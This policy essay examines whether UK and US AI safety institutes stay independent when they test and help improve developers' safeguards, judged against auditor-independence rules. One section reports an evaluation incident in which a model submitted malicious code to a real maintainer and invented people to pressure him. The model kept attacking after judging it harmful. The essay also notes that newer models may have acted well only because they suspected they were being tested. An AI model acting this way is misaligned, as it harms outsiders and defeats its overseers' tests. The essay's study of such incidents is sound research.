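Their role with the prototypes is less clear. Anthropic wrote that testers could "evaluate and iterate on protection systems before they went live", which can mean testing one version after another or helping to change the system. The SEC would allow an auditor to comment on a contractor's draft and suggest improvements, but not to share the drafting, and Anthropic's wording could describe either.

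The institutes' general advice deserves more attention than it has had. Anthropic credited them with helping to improve its approach to evidence requirements, monitoring after release and rapid response. Anthropic also learned from their questions where it might need more evidence to support its view of the threats. Advice about monitoring is fairly harmless as long as the company does the monitoring itself, because the SEC regards monitoring as management's job.

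Advice about evidence is more delicate, because an institute may later have to judge whether the evidence is good enough. A developer that has gathered what AISI suggested will expect AISI to be satisfied, and if AISI is not, it will have to explain why its own suggestions were inadequate. The nearest service in accounting is advice on how to treat a planned transaction in the accounts. American auditors may give this advice with the audit committee's consent, although it resembles Andersen's work on Enron's Raptors. But Andersen was helping Enron make a structure pass, whereas AISI and CAISI were asking developers for more evidence.

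### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier it had developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA is not an AI institute, but its work with Anthropic shows that a government assessor can go as far as developing a tool with a company.

The NNSA began as an assessor. Its staff spent a year red-teaming Anthropic's model, Claude, in a secure environment to see whether it could help spread nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that these tests also gave the agency a list of indicators that a conversation might be about developing a weapon. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to use it.

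The two sides then divided the work as follows:

1. The NNSA supplied the risk indicators and some example prompts.
2. Anthropic turned the indicators into a classifier that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones about subjects such as energy or medicine.
3. Anthropic wrote hundreds of artificial test prompts based on the agency's examples, ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results.
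4. The NNSA confirmed whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels and suggested changes.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

These figures are weaker evidence about everyday use than they seem. All the errors were missed weapons prompts, so the figures imply that about 73% of the test set concerned weapons, whereas real conversations about nuclear subjects are mostly innocent. The test used more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If it used about 300, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would have roughly a one-in-eleven chance of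 flagging none of them. When Anthropic ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviewed flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless.

The larger problem for independence is that every stage depended on the NNSA's judgment. The agency decided what was suspicious, provided the examples on which the test prompts were based, and confirmed the results. The test could therefore show that Anthropic had followed the agency's indicators, but not that the indicators were the right ones. If the agency had overlooked some route to a weapon, the classifier and the test would probably both have missed it.

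An accounting firm that did this for an audit client would break the rule against self-review. SEC staff object even when an auditor supplies templates for financial statements, and the indicators were a working part of the finished product. The agency also came close to acting as management when it helped decide which conversations the company should treat as dangerous. Anthropic built and ran the software, but that would not excuse an accounting firm under the American rules since 2002.

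The audit rules imply that the NNSA is a poor choice to tell the public how well this classifier works, though it can still assess what Claude knows about nuclear weapons when the classifier is off. They don't imply that the NNSA should have refused to help with the classifier. The rules assume that a company can buy forbidden services from another firm, but Anthropic could not hire another firm with the government's nuclear secrets. A cleaner separation of roles would not have justified a worse classifier.

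Anthropic reported one check that did not depend on the agency. Some of its red-teamers sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and the classifier flagged them. Anthropic was still evaluating its own product, but the testers were not trying to make this classifier look good.

### Writing the practices

An institute can also shape a developer's safeguards indirectly, by helping to write the practices that developers follow. In a speech on 22 September 2026, the British prime minister committed the government to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, sets out the practices the institute considers most urgent. It argues that AI has advanced faster than several of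 the methods for managing its risks, especially now that risks arise while a model is still in development.

AISI plans to work with developers and others on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", and said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". For now, it is advising a whole industry in public, where anyone can object, which is less troubling than advising one company privately.

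The conflict would arise if AISI later assessed developers against those practices. Suppose a developer adopts a monitoring method that AISI helped write, and the method fails. AISI could report that the developer had applied the method badly or that the method itself was no good. The second finding would be a criticism of AISI's own work and of the developers that helped write the method. The developer could also say it had done what AISI recommended, much as Enron's accountants said Andersen had approved their treatment of the Raptors.

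This may soon be a practical question. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of independent verification of developers' safety claims and the absence of safety evidence before release. If the government fills those gaps, somebody will have to check the evidence, and AISI is an obvious candidate.

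Writing standards and checking compliance can be compatible. The PCAOB does both for auditors, and few people regard this as a breach of independence. But the PCAOB is a regulator with legal powers, and it does not help individual accounting firms carry out their audits. AISI would combine three roles if it wrote practices with developers, helped developers apply them and then reported on the results.

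AISI has already done some of this. In February 2025 it proposed principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, and on 29 May it published an example of a safety case for such safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. AISI also began its rounds with OpenAI in May, so it was advising developers on how to show that their safeguards worked while helping one of them improve its safeguards.

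The institutes also write guidance for assessors. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first best-practice document from an international network of institutes, whose members include Britain and the United States. The document gives outside evaluators advice on choosing tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping records. An institute that uses this guidance follows rules it helped set, as accountants did when their profession wrote its own auditing standards. The rules may be too lenient on assessors as a result, but writing them doesn't involve an institute in a developer's safeguards.

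### Similar work in 2026

The same mixture of testing and help has spread to more companies. MeriTalk reported in May 2026 that CAISI had signed security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) adds that the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were renegotiated and continued. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential and in the next sentence welcomed "expanded industry collaborations". He evidently saw no tension between the two, and there need not be any if the collaboration consists of access for testing.

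On 5 May AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft to evaluate dangerous capabilities, test safeguards and research society's resilience to AI. By the audit tests, evaluating capabilities raises no self-review problem, but testing safeguards could become like the work with OpenAI if it runs through many rounds. In July the institute described what it had learned from red-teaming AI companies' internal monitors. This is similar to its work on Anthropic's classifiers and raises the same question of whether the institute only exposed weaknesses or also helped design the next version.

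Institutes also share work with developers through joint research. AISI signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and had earlier studied deliberately corrupted training data with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Co-authors share an interest in how others receive their paper, though this matters less if the institute never has to assess the method they developed.

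The table shows how an audit regulator would probably rule if an institute were an accounting firm and the developer its audit client. "Allowed" assumes that someone other than the developer's managers had approved any work that needs pre-approval.

| Activity | Documented case | Principle engaged | Verdict by the audit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring what a model can do without its safeguards | AISI and Microsoft | None | Allowed |
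| Reporting a flaw that the developer then fixes | CAISI and ChatGPT Agent | None | Allowed |
| Retesting a particular repair | AISI and OpenAI | Self-review, if the institute suggested the repair | Allowed if the developer designed the repair |
| Testing successive prototypes | AISI and CAISI with Anthropic | Self-review | Allowed for comments on a draft; forbidden for shared design |
| Advising on the evidence a developer needs | AISI and CAISI with Anthropic | Self-review | Allowed, but close to the advice that failed at Enron |
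| Giving a view on improvements it contributed to, which the developer publishes | AISI and OpenAI | Self-review; advocacy | Doubtful as an independent opinion |
| Joint research | AISI with Google DeepMind and with Anthropic | Sharing an interest | Depends on whether the institute later assesses the result |
| Helping to write practices for developers | AISI's October 2026 statement | Self-review; sharing an interest | Allowed as public advice; doubtful if the institute later assesses compliance |
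| Supplying part of a safeguard and confirming its test results | NNSA and Anthropic | Self-review; acting as management | Forbidden |

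## What an unpaid institute still depends on

Developers do not pay AISI or CAISI for testing, so neither institute loses a fee when it publishes bad news. This is the most obvious flaw in the comparison with auditors. But a fee biases an auditor only because the client can withdraw it, and developers can withdraw other things from an institute, the most valuable being access to their models. AI companies also contribute to a research fund that AISI runs, and they can offer its staff better-paid jobs. Each institute also belongs to a government, which may have its own reasons to want a developer treated leniently.

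The evidence is strongest for access, because AISI lost some of its access for at least a month in autumn 2026. Much less evidence suggests that company money or the hope of a job has ever changed a finding.

### Access as payment in kind

An institute can test a released model as any customer could, but its deepest work needs access that only the developer can give. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026, AISI can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests because it is a "trusted testing partner". Developers also let AISI read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. AISI's researchers later wrote that they could not have understood the July incident without the chain of thought.

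An audit firm that loses a client can replace the income with another client's. AISI cannot make up for losing access to Anthropic's models by testing OpenAI's, because it would learn nothing about Anthropic's from them. Every leading developer is therefore an important client of AISI in the sense that worries accountants, even though neither pays the other.

A developer can also reduce an institute's access without announcing it, much as managers could once trim an auditor's consulting contract. It could provide fewer test versions, less time or less of the model's reasoning. Shutting the institute out completely is riskier because the press may notice. The developer would also lose a skilled team that finds flaws in its products for free, and some of the credit it gets for cooperating with a government. These risks give an institute some bargaining power, though it is hard to say how much.

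### How AISI lost early access and got it back

Anthropic offers the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.1, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which lets vetted users do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Fable blocks. AISI received an early Mythos model in April 2026, before its release. In August, AISI reported that a later model, Mythos 5, had tried to attack real people during an AISI test.

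In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before releasing it. This was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with developers, including Anthropic (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

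Commentators disagreed about how much this mattered. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who wrote that an institute relying on volunteered models "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. The article also gives the counter-argument that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so one missing model might not mean a change of policy.

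It soon looked more like a policy. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) took the request to include the models launched that week.

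In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Asked why, the official began, "Because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model.

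On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had withdrawn the request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the change to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The White House and the two developers did not immediately answer questions from Reuters, according to its report *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

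The often-quoted figure of 17 days, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri use, is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. AISI went without Mythos 5.1 for longer, since that decision was already public by 10 September.

### Why Anthropic held the model back

The evidence that Anthropic was punishing AISI for its August report is weak, although the timing invites suspicion. In its launch announcement, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to certain US organisations and said it was working with the US government to include foreign partners, which suggests that the US government set the limit. The White House's request also covered OpenAI, whose model was responsible for only two of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's report. Anthropic also kept working with AISI to investigate the incident.

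Security may also have played a part. Anthropic had paused some outside cybersecurity tests after the summer's incidents, and AISI had just disclosed that it let a model reach the open internet during a test no one was monitoring live. A developer could reasonably hesitate to give that team a newer model, though Anthropic has not publicly cited this as its reason.

The White House official told Politico that American review had come first for "every new frontier model". But Ticong points out that AISI tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also restricted to selected US organisations after a government review, and the official's explanation does not address this. Perhaps US agencies had finished with that model before AISI received it. Outsiders could not check the request against a published procedure, because the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing such models in August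 but kept it private, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### What AISI could do about it

AISI had no legal power to respond, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that only legislation could give it one. De Zoete could tell the public that AISI did not have the model, but this had none of the force of an auditor's disclaimer, because Anthropic did not need AISI's opinion to release the model. AISI regained access because a minister persuaded another government to change its mind.

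Auditor independence rules were designed to guard against pressure from managers who want a favourable opinion. Here the pressure came instead from the US government, which was neither the company under test nor AISI's employer. The developers may even have preferred to keep sharing their models.

The White House's hold might have tempted AISI to please Washington rather than Anthropic, because softening a report on Claude would not have ended it. If the episode made AISI more cautious, it may have become more reluctant to embarrass Washington, for example by criticising an American policy or a company the administration favours.

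A British right of access would have helped only partly. Parliament could require any developer that sells a model in Britain to let AISI test it first. That might have covered Claude Opus 5.5, but it would not easily have reached Mythos 5.1, which only US organisations could use. The White House could also have turned its request into an order. Bloomberg reported that earlier in 2026 the US government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer given opposite orders by London and Washington would probably obey its home government.

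### How much fear a collaboration can afford

DeAngelo's formula shows how much honesty an institute can lose before its closeness to developers stops being worthwhile. All the figures here are invented. "Full reporting" means the institute publishes a weakness and how serious it is once the developer has had time to fix it. An institute falls short if it leaves the weakness out, plays it down or delays publication until the finding is useless.

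Suppose an institute that tests only released models, without help from the developer, has a 0.5 chance of discovering a serious weakness and a 0.95 chance of reporting it fully. The public then has a 0.475 chance of learning about the weakness:

*0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475*

Collaboration gives the institute better access and raises discovery to 0.8, but makes it less willing to criticise, so full reporting falls to 0.7:

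*0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56*

The public is better off, even though the institute now keeps back three in ten of the weaknesses it finds. To find the point where collaboration stops paying, divide the original 0.475 by the new chance of discovery:

*0.475 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.59*

If full reporting drops below about 0.59, the public would learn more from the institute that knew less.

The answer depends on the initial chance of discovery. In the similar example for auditors, that chance began at 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the same fall in reporting made investors slightly worse off. So collaboration with an institute is most valuable where an outsider would find little alone.

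Fear of losing access is only one reason reporting falls. Suppose it accounts for 0.15 of the drop from 0.95 to 0.70, and the other 0.10 comes from friendly relations with the developer's engineers and reluctance to criticise the institute's own advice. The table shows what happens when the fear grows or when a law removes it.

| Situation | Chance of discovery | Chance of full reporting | Chance the public learns |
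|---|---|---|---|
| No collaboration | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Voluntary collaboration | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Voluntary collaboration, with twice the fear of losing access | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Legal right of access, with a helpful developer | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Legal right of access, with a grudging developer | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Doubling the institute's fear of losing access is enough to make collaboration harmful in this example. A legal right of access produces the best result because the institute can publish without risking its access to the next model. Reporting still does not return to 0.95, because the engineers remain friendly and the institute remains reluctant to admit that its advice failed.

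The last row shows the risk of a badly written law. A developer under a legal duty might hand over the model and nothing else. AISI would then lose the special test versions, the regular meetings and the information about how the safeguards work. If discovery fell to 0.65 as a result, the public would learn about as much as it does under the voluntary arrangement, so a right to the model alone might not be worth much.

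On the same figures, the public usually loses more than it gains when an institute softens a report to keep access to later models, though the institute may tell itself otherwise. Say each new model has one serious weakness, and publishing a harsh report carries a 20% risk of losing special access to the next three. Losing access to a model would cut the chance of discovering its weakness by 0.3. The expected loss from publishing is therefore 0.2 × 3 × 0.3, or 0.18 of a discovery, while hiding the finding deprives the public of a whole one. This calculation leaves out the repairs that developers make with the institute's help, which could justify softening the report if they were valuable enough. But an institute that loses access also loses prestige and perhaps some of its budget, so it may fear the loss more than the public should.

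### What AISI published anyway

AISI's reports did not become noticeably gentler that autumn. It published its unwelcome finding about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, four days after Politico's story and while the White House's hold was still in force. On 23 October, less than two weeks after the reported reversal, it published a long, unflattering study of Claude Mythos 5.

The study examined what had gone wrong in July. AISI had set AI agents a security challenge, which was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

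During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as "personas", which suggested that it thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They went back to the point just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its own work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and separately asked it whether an attack would be harmful.

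After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was out of bounds. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. It often defended the attacks with bad arguments. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers called this a form of "motivated reasoning".

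They also ran eight models through simulations based on 100 new scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Of the newer Claude models, Mythos 5.1 tried in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none.

Järviniemi and colleagues did not present those last figures as a success for Anthropic, though a friendly assessor could easily have done so. The newer models suspected much more often that they were being tested, and may have behaved well for that reason. The researchers therefore wrote that they could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developer intends. They were similarly careful about OpenAI's bad result, because GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses from its tools were fake. This is good evidence of independence in fact, since an assessor with a motive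 to please would have been tempted to play down the first caveat.

Ticong reports that Anthropic's own testing found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs of Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. This result is worse for Mythos 5.1 than AISI's figure, but the two do not conflict, because the teams used different scenarios and counted different things. The figures suggest that an outside test is not always harsher than a developer's own.

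The study also shows that limited access can restrict what an institute finds even when a developer cooperates. Järviniemi and colleagues suspected that Anthropic's training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the information about training needed to confirm it, so AISI could describe the model's behaviour in detail but could not establish what caused it.

### AISI was also investigating itself

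AISI's criticism of Mythos 5 is weaker evidence of independence than it appears, because the incident happened in AISI's own evaluation. AISI had opened the test to the internet and switched off the developers' filters. It had no monitoring built to stop a run in progress and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules.

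AISI therefore had a reason to blame the model, since every fault in Mythos 5 made AISI's own mistakes look less important. The October study covered only the model's alignment and left AISI's security arrangements to other publications. That division was sensible, but it meant that AISI's most detailed study examined the model's faults and not AISI's own.

In the August report, AISI admitted that its choices had to some degree enabled the behaviour. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it conceded that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable. An institute trying to protect its reputation would probably have reported less.

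Anthropic had the opposite interest, because a badly designed test would make its model look less dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same basic count as AISI's study, published the same day: Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Agreement between parties with opposite motives is reassuring, but the teams had shared and discussed their findings as they worked. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, will provide a better check if its review goes beyond what AISI and Anthropic have already said. AISI was giving METR the transcripts for this purpose.

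Neither the August report nor the October study can show how often AISI withholds findings. To estimate the chance of full reporting, an outsider would need to know about the weaknesses that AISI found and did not publish. Three harsh publications in three months show that AISI is willing to publish criticism, but it could have produced them whether it published nearly all its serious findings or only half.

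### Company money for research

AISI also raises money for outside research. In February 2026 it announced that the Alignment Project, its fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended, would support 60 projects and had reached £27 million with the help of new partners. Contributors to such programmes include AI companies, which can give cash or credits for cloud computing.

The sum is large compared with AISI's budget of £66 million a year, but it is a poor measure of dependence because it does not separate developers' contributions from those of other partners. The grants also go to outside researchers, so if a company withdrew, those researchers would lose funding first, and AISI could still pay its own testers. This makes the fund less worrying than Andersen's fees from Enron, which paid the people who did the audit.

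The fund could still create a bias. AISI's leaders would be embarrassed if a partner left after a critical report, and a researcher who relies on a company's computing credits may avoid questions that the company dislikes. AISI and the company would also share an interest in the fund's success, the kind of tie SEC staff object to in auditors. None of the published findings about Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra suggests that the fund has influenced AISI's testing.

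### Staff who move between institutes and developers

AISI needs people who understand the most advanced models, and many such people have worked for developers. By February 2024 it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than private companies.

Recruits from a developer know where its weaknesses are likely to be, which helps with discovery. But they may find it awkward to criticise former colleagues, and may still own shares in the company. They might also have to test a safeguard they helped build, which would give AISI a self-review problem even if it had never advised the developer.

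The pay gap creates a different temptation for people thinking of leaving. A tester who hopes to join a developer is in a similar position to an auditor who hopes to sell a client more services. This doesn't obviously make the tester lenient, because developers want security researchers who can break their models, and a tester might do better by publishing an impressive attack. The danger may be greater in vaguer judgments, such as whether a company's safety evidence is adequate, where a harsh verdict annoys a future employer without showing much skill.

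People who leave AISI do sometimes criticize AI companies publicly. In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies did not have the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. One example does not settle the matter, especially since people often speak more freely after they leave. The audit rules impose a cooling-off period because such ties are a risk even when they have not corrupted a particular audit.

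### The government's own interests

Even an institute with guaranteed access and no company money would answer to ministers. The British government has a stake in developers' success, partly through agreements on investment and on using their models in public services. Butcher reports that the government also plans to use advanced AI to protect its departments from cyberattacks. A minister negotiating with a company may not welcome a damaging report about it from an institute in the minister's own department.

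British politics can also push AISI towards findings that harm developers. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue common safety standards. In October Narayan was preparing to argue that developers could not be left to regulate themselves. Alarming findings from AISI would help both make their case. An auditor's bias usually favours the client, but an institute's could favour or harm a developer, depending on what the government wants at the time.

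Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal would give AISI another interest. They want it to help British firms that test and certify AI systems become trusted suppliers. The government thinks this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. AISI would then be promoting an industry whose customers include the developers it assesses. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would first have to widen AISI's mandate.

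CAISI is more exposed to politics than AISI. The White House removed CAISI's director in April, and the administration openly wants American AI companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI jointly reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models in cyber capability. That result was convenient for Washington, which does not make it wrong. In other work that month, AISI reached a less convenient result. It found that recent models anyone can download, including the Chinese DeepSeek V4-Pro, were only four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

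## What an institute's findings can support, and who relies on them

How much these pressures matter depends on what an institute is reporting. A working attack proves that a safeguard is weak, even if the institute that found it has helped the developer for years. A favourable finding, such as that testers found nothing or that a safeguard is now strong, is only as reliable as the testers' effort and candour. A clean audit opinion is also a favourable finding, which is a large part of why auditors need strict independence rules. AISI and CAISI mostly report weaknesses and dangerous abilities. In 2026, however, American officials began to treat government testing as a step towards releasing a model, so more now depends on favourable findings, which are the hardest to trust.

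### An audit opinion and a test result

Audit opinions use nearly the same wording for every company. A clean opinion states that the accounts are fair in all material respects and that the auditor has obtained "reasonable assurance" of this, which means a high level of confidence but not certainty. A listed company in the US has to file the opinion with its accounts, so its managers cannot withhold a bad one. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy newly offered shares can sue an auditor that certified materially wrong figures. The auditor's main defence is that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the figures.

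Institute findings have no standard form, and no law requires developers to obtain them. Suing over a mistaken finding would be difficult, at least in the US. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for many kinds of negligence, excludes claims for misrepresentation.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also refused to offer anything like an audit opinion. It wrote in 2024 that the science was "too nascent" to give confident assurances that a system is safe. In describing its methods, AISI explained that users can extend what a model does with better prompts, further training or extra software, and it thought its testers were still far from being able to draw out as much as a determined user might. It also worried that someone might manipulate future systems to fail particular tests. Evaluators and developers had not agreed which abilities are too dangerous or what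 protections each one calls for, so there was no agreed standard for judging even a perfect measurement, whereas auditors can judge accounts against published accounting principles.

### Where the findings appear

The developer usually hears the results first, since AISI tries to report them before a model's release, while the developer can still act on them. These private reports presumably hold the most detail, and outsiders see only what AISI or the developer chooses to publish.

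Some findings then reach the public through a system card, a document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has a passage on each institute's hacking tests. Both institutes tested a version close to the final model and another that refused fewer hacking requests. According to CAISI's passage, which gives no scores, GPT-5.5 did better than earlier GPT models on a set of hacking challenges and a test of finding vulnerabilities, but experts who probed it by hand saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex.

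AISI's passage is much more informative. On AISI's expert-level short tasks, GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 90.5% when allowed five attempts, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4. The margins of error were about 13 and 20 points, so the difference could be partly luck. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours, in one of ten attempts. AISI thought the result might mean the model could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself, though the simulation had no active defenders.

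OpenAI published this uncomfortable result along with its limits, which counts in favour of system cards as a source. But a reader can't tell what else the institutes told OpenAI, or whether CAISI gave the company scores that it left out.

The institutes also publish their own evaluations. According to the think tank CEPA, AISI published an evaluation of Claude Mythos within a week, warning that the model could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. CAISI published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026.

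### Who decides what the public sees

In 2024 AISI described a routine that makes it harder to soften a report after the results come in. Before receiving a model, its staff wrote down their methods and drafted the report, including the kind of headline claims they expected to make. Research directors and outside advisers reviewed the plan. AISI did not explain who could stop a finished report, but ministers presumably could, because AISI is part of a government department.

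CAISI has lost control of its publications. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on the models it reviewed. The order came amid concern that people might use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing internally and sharing results within government.

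Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June (*CAISI Letter*, Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted the security concerns but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers. He particularly valued CAISI's reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models. The pause evidently had exceptions, since CAISI and AISI reported jointly on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. But in November ABC News still described the centre as having stopped publishing its research.

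Institutes have good reason to keep some results secret, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help criminals. They can still publish other findings, as AISI did in its report on Mythos. Selective publication can mislead even when every published report is accurate. If CAISI may publish the failings of Chinese models but not American ones, readers will get a false picture of both.

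In DeAngelo's terms, CAISI's staff may be willing to report a weakness, but the public's chance of hearing about it is close to zero if the White House forbids publication. CAISI also cannot correct a developer that overstates what the institute's tests showed. By contrast, a company that disagrees with its auditor's opinion still has to file it.

The White House's control is partly informal. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026), citing a report by The Information, traces this control to about April, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. Critics told ABC News they feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought the move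 could bring CAISI more influence and money, which could happen even if the critics are right.

### Why "nothing found" takes more trust than a working attack

An expert with the right access can repeat an attack to see whether it works, but can't confirm a failure to find one in the same way, because the next tester may try harder. In the GPT-5.5 tests, for example, if the model's true success rate on the network attack was one in ten, AISI would have had a 59% chance of seeing no success in five attempts and a 35% chance of seeing none in ten. AISI also found that the model's performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process per attempt. A tester with less patience or a smaller budget could honestly have reported that GPT-5.5 could not carry out the attack.

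DeAngelo's formula shows what this means for someone reading a report. Suppose a safeguard has an even chance of having a serious weakness, and a tester reports none. The table compares four testers, using invented figures. The middle column is the chance of finding a real weakness multiplied by the chance of reporting it.

| Tester | Chance of finding and reporting a real weakness | Chance the weakness exists, after the tester reports none |
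|---|---|---|
| Thorough and candid | 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 19% |
| Thorough but reluctant to criticise | 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 | 31% |
| Candid but quick to give up | 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48 | 34% |
| Reluctant and quick to give up | 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35 | 39% |

For the first tester, the weakness exists and goes unreported in 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 of all cases. In another 0.5 there is no weakness to report. If this tester doesn't report a weakness, the chance that one exists is therefore 0.12 ÷ 0.62, or about 19%. The lack of a finding from the last tester is much weaker evidence that there is no weakness, and an outsider usually can't tell which of the four wrote the report. If any of them demonstrates an attack that works, the chance that the weakness exists is 100%.

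Self-review therefore weakens an institute's favourable findings far more than its critical ones. An institute that helped design a safeguard may stop trying to break it too soon or explain away what it finds, so a clean result is less informative. Its critical findings are, if anything, more believable than an outsider's, because it is also criticising its own work.

AISI plans its tests in advance, which gives clean results some protection because staff who have committed to a method cannot quietly do less. But the plans only set guidelines for how testers should search for attacks. They must leave the final prompts open because a good attacker improvises. Bias is most likely in the decision to stop searching, which is also the hardest decision to specify in advance.

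Tests of a specific fix are easier to trust, though they do not rule out other ways to bypass a model's protections. Expert red-teamers found ways to bypass GPT-5.5's protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI reported that the final version blocked the serious ones they had found.

Even when an attack works, someone has to judge how serious it is, and that judgment can be biased. AISI and CAISI often test with some protections switched off, and may disagree with a developer about whether an ordinary attacker could carry out the same attack. An institute that is friendly with the developer might call a dangerous flaw minor, while one that wants attention might call a minor flaw dangerous.

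### Whether refusing to certify is enough

Defenders of the institutes can argue that auditor-style rules are unnecessary because the institutes certify nothing. AISI makes no promise that a model is safe and has no say over its release, so nobody is entitled to rely on it as investors rely on an auditor. Strict separation would also limit what an institute learns about the systems it tests.

This is a good defence of reporting flaws and measuring what models can do, but it does not cover favourable statements about safeguards. AISI ruled out certification in 2024, but in the same document it called evaluations "a key tool for decision-makers" judging whether a system's protections are sufficient. A decision-maker who uses a test that way is relying on it, even if the tester does not call it certification.

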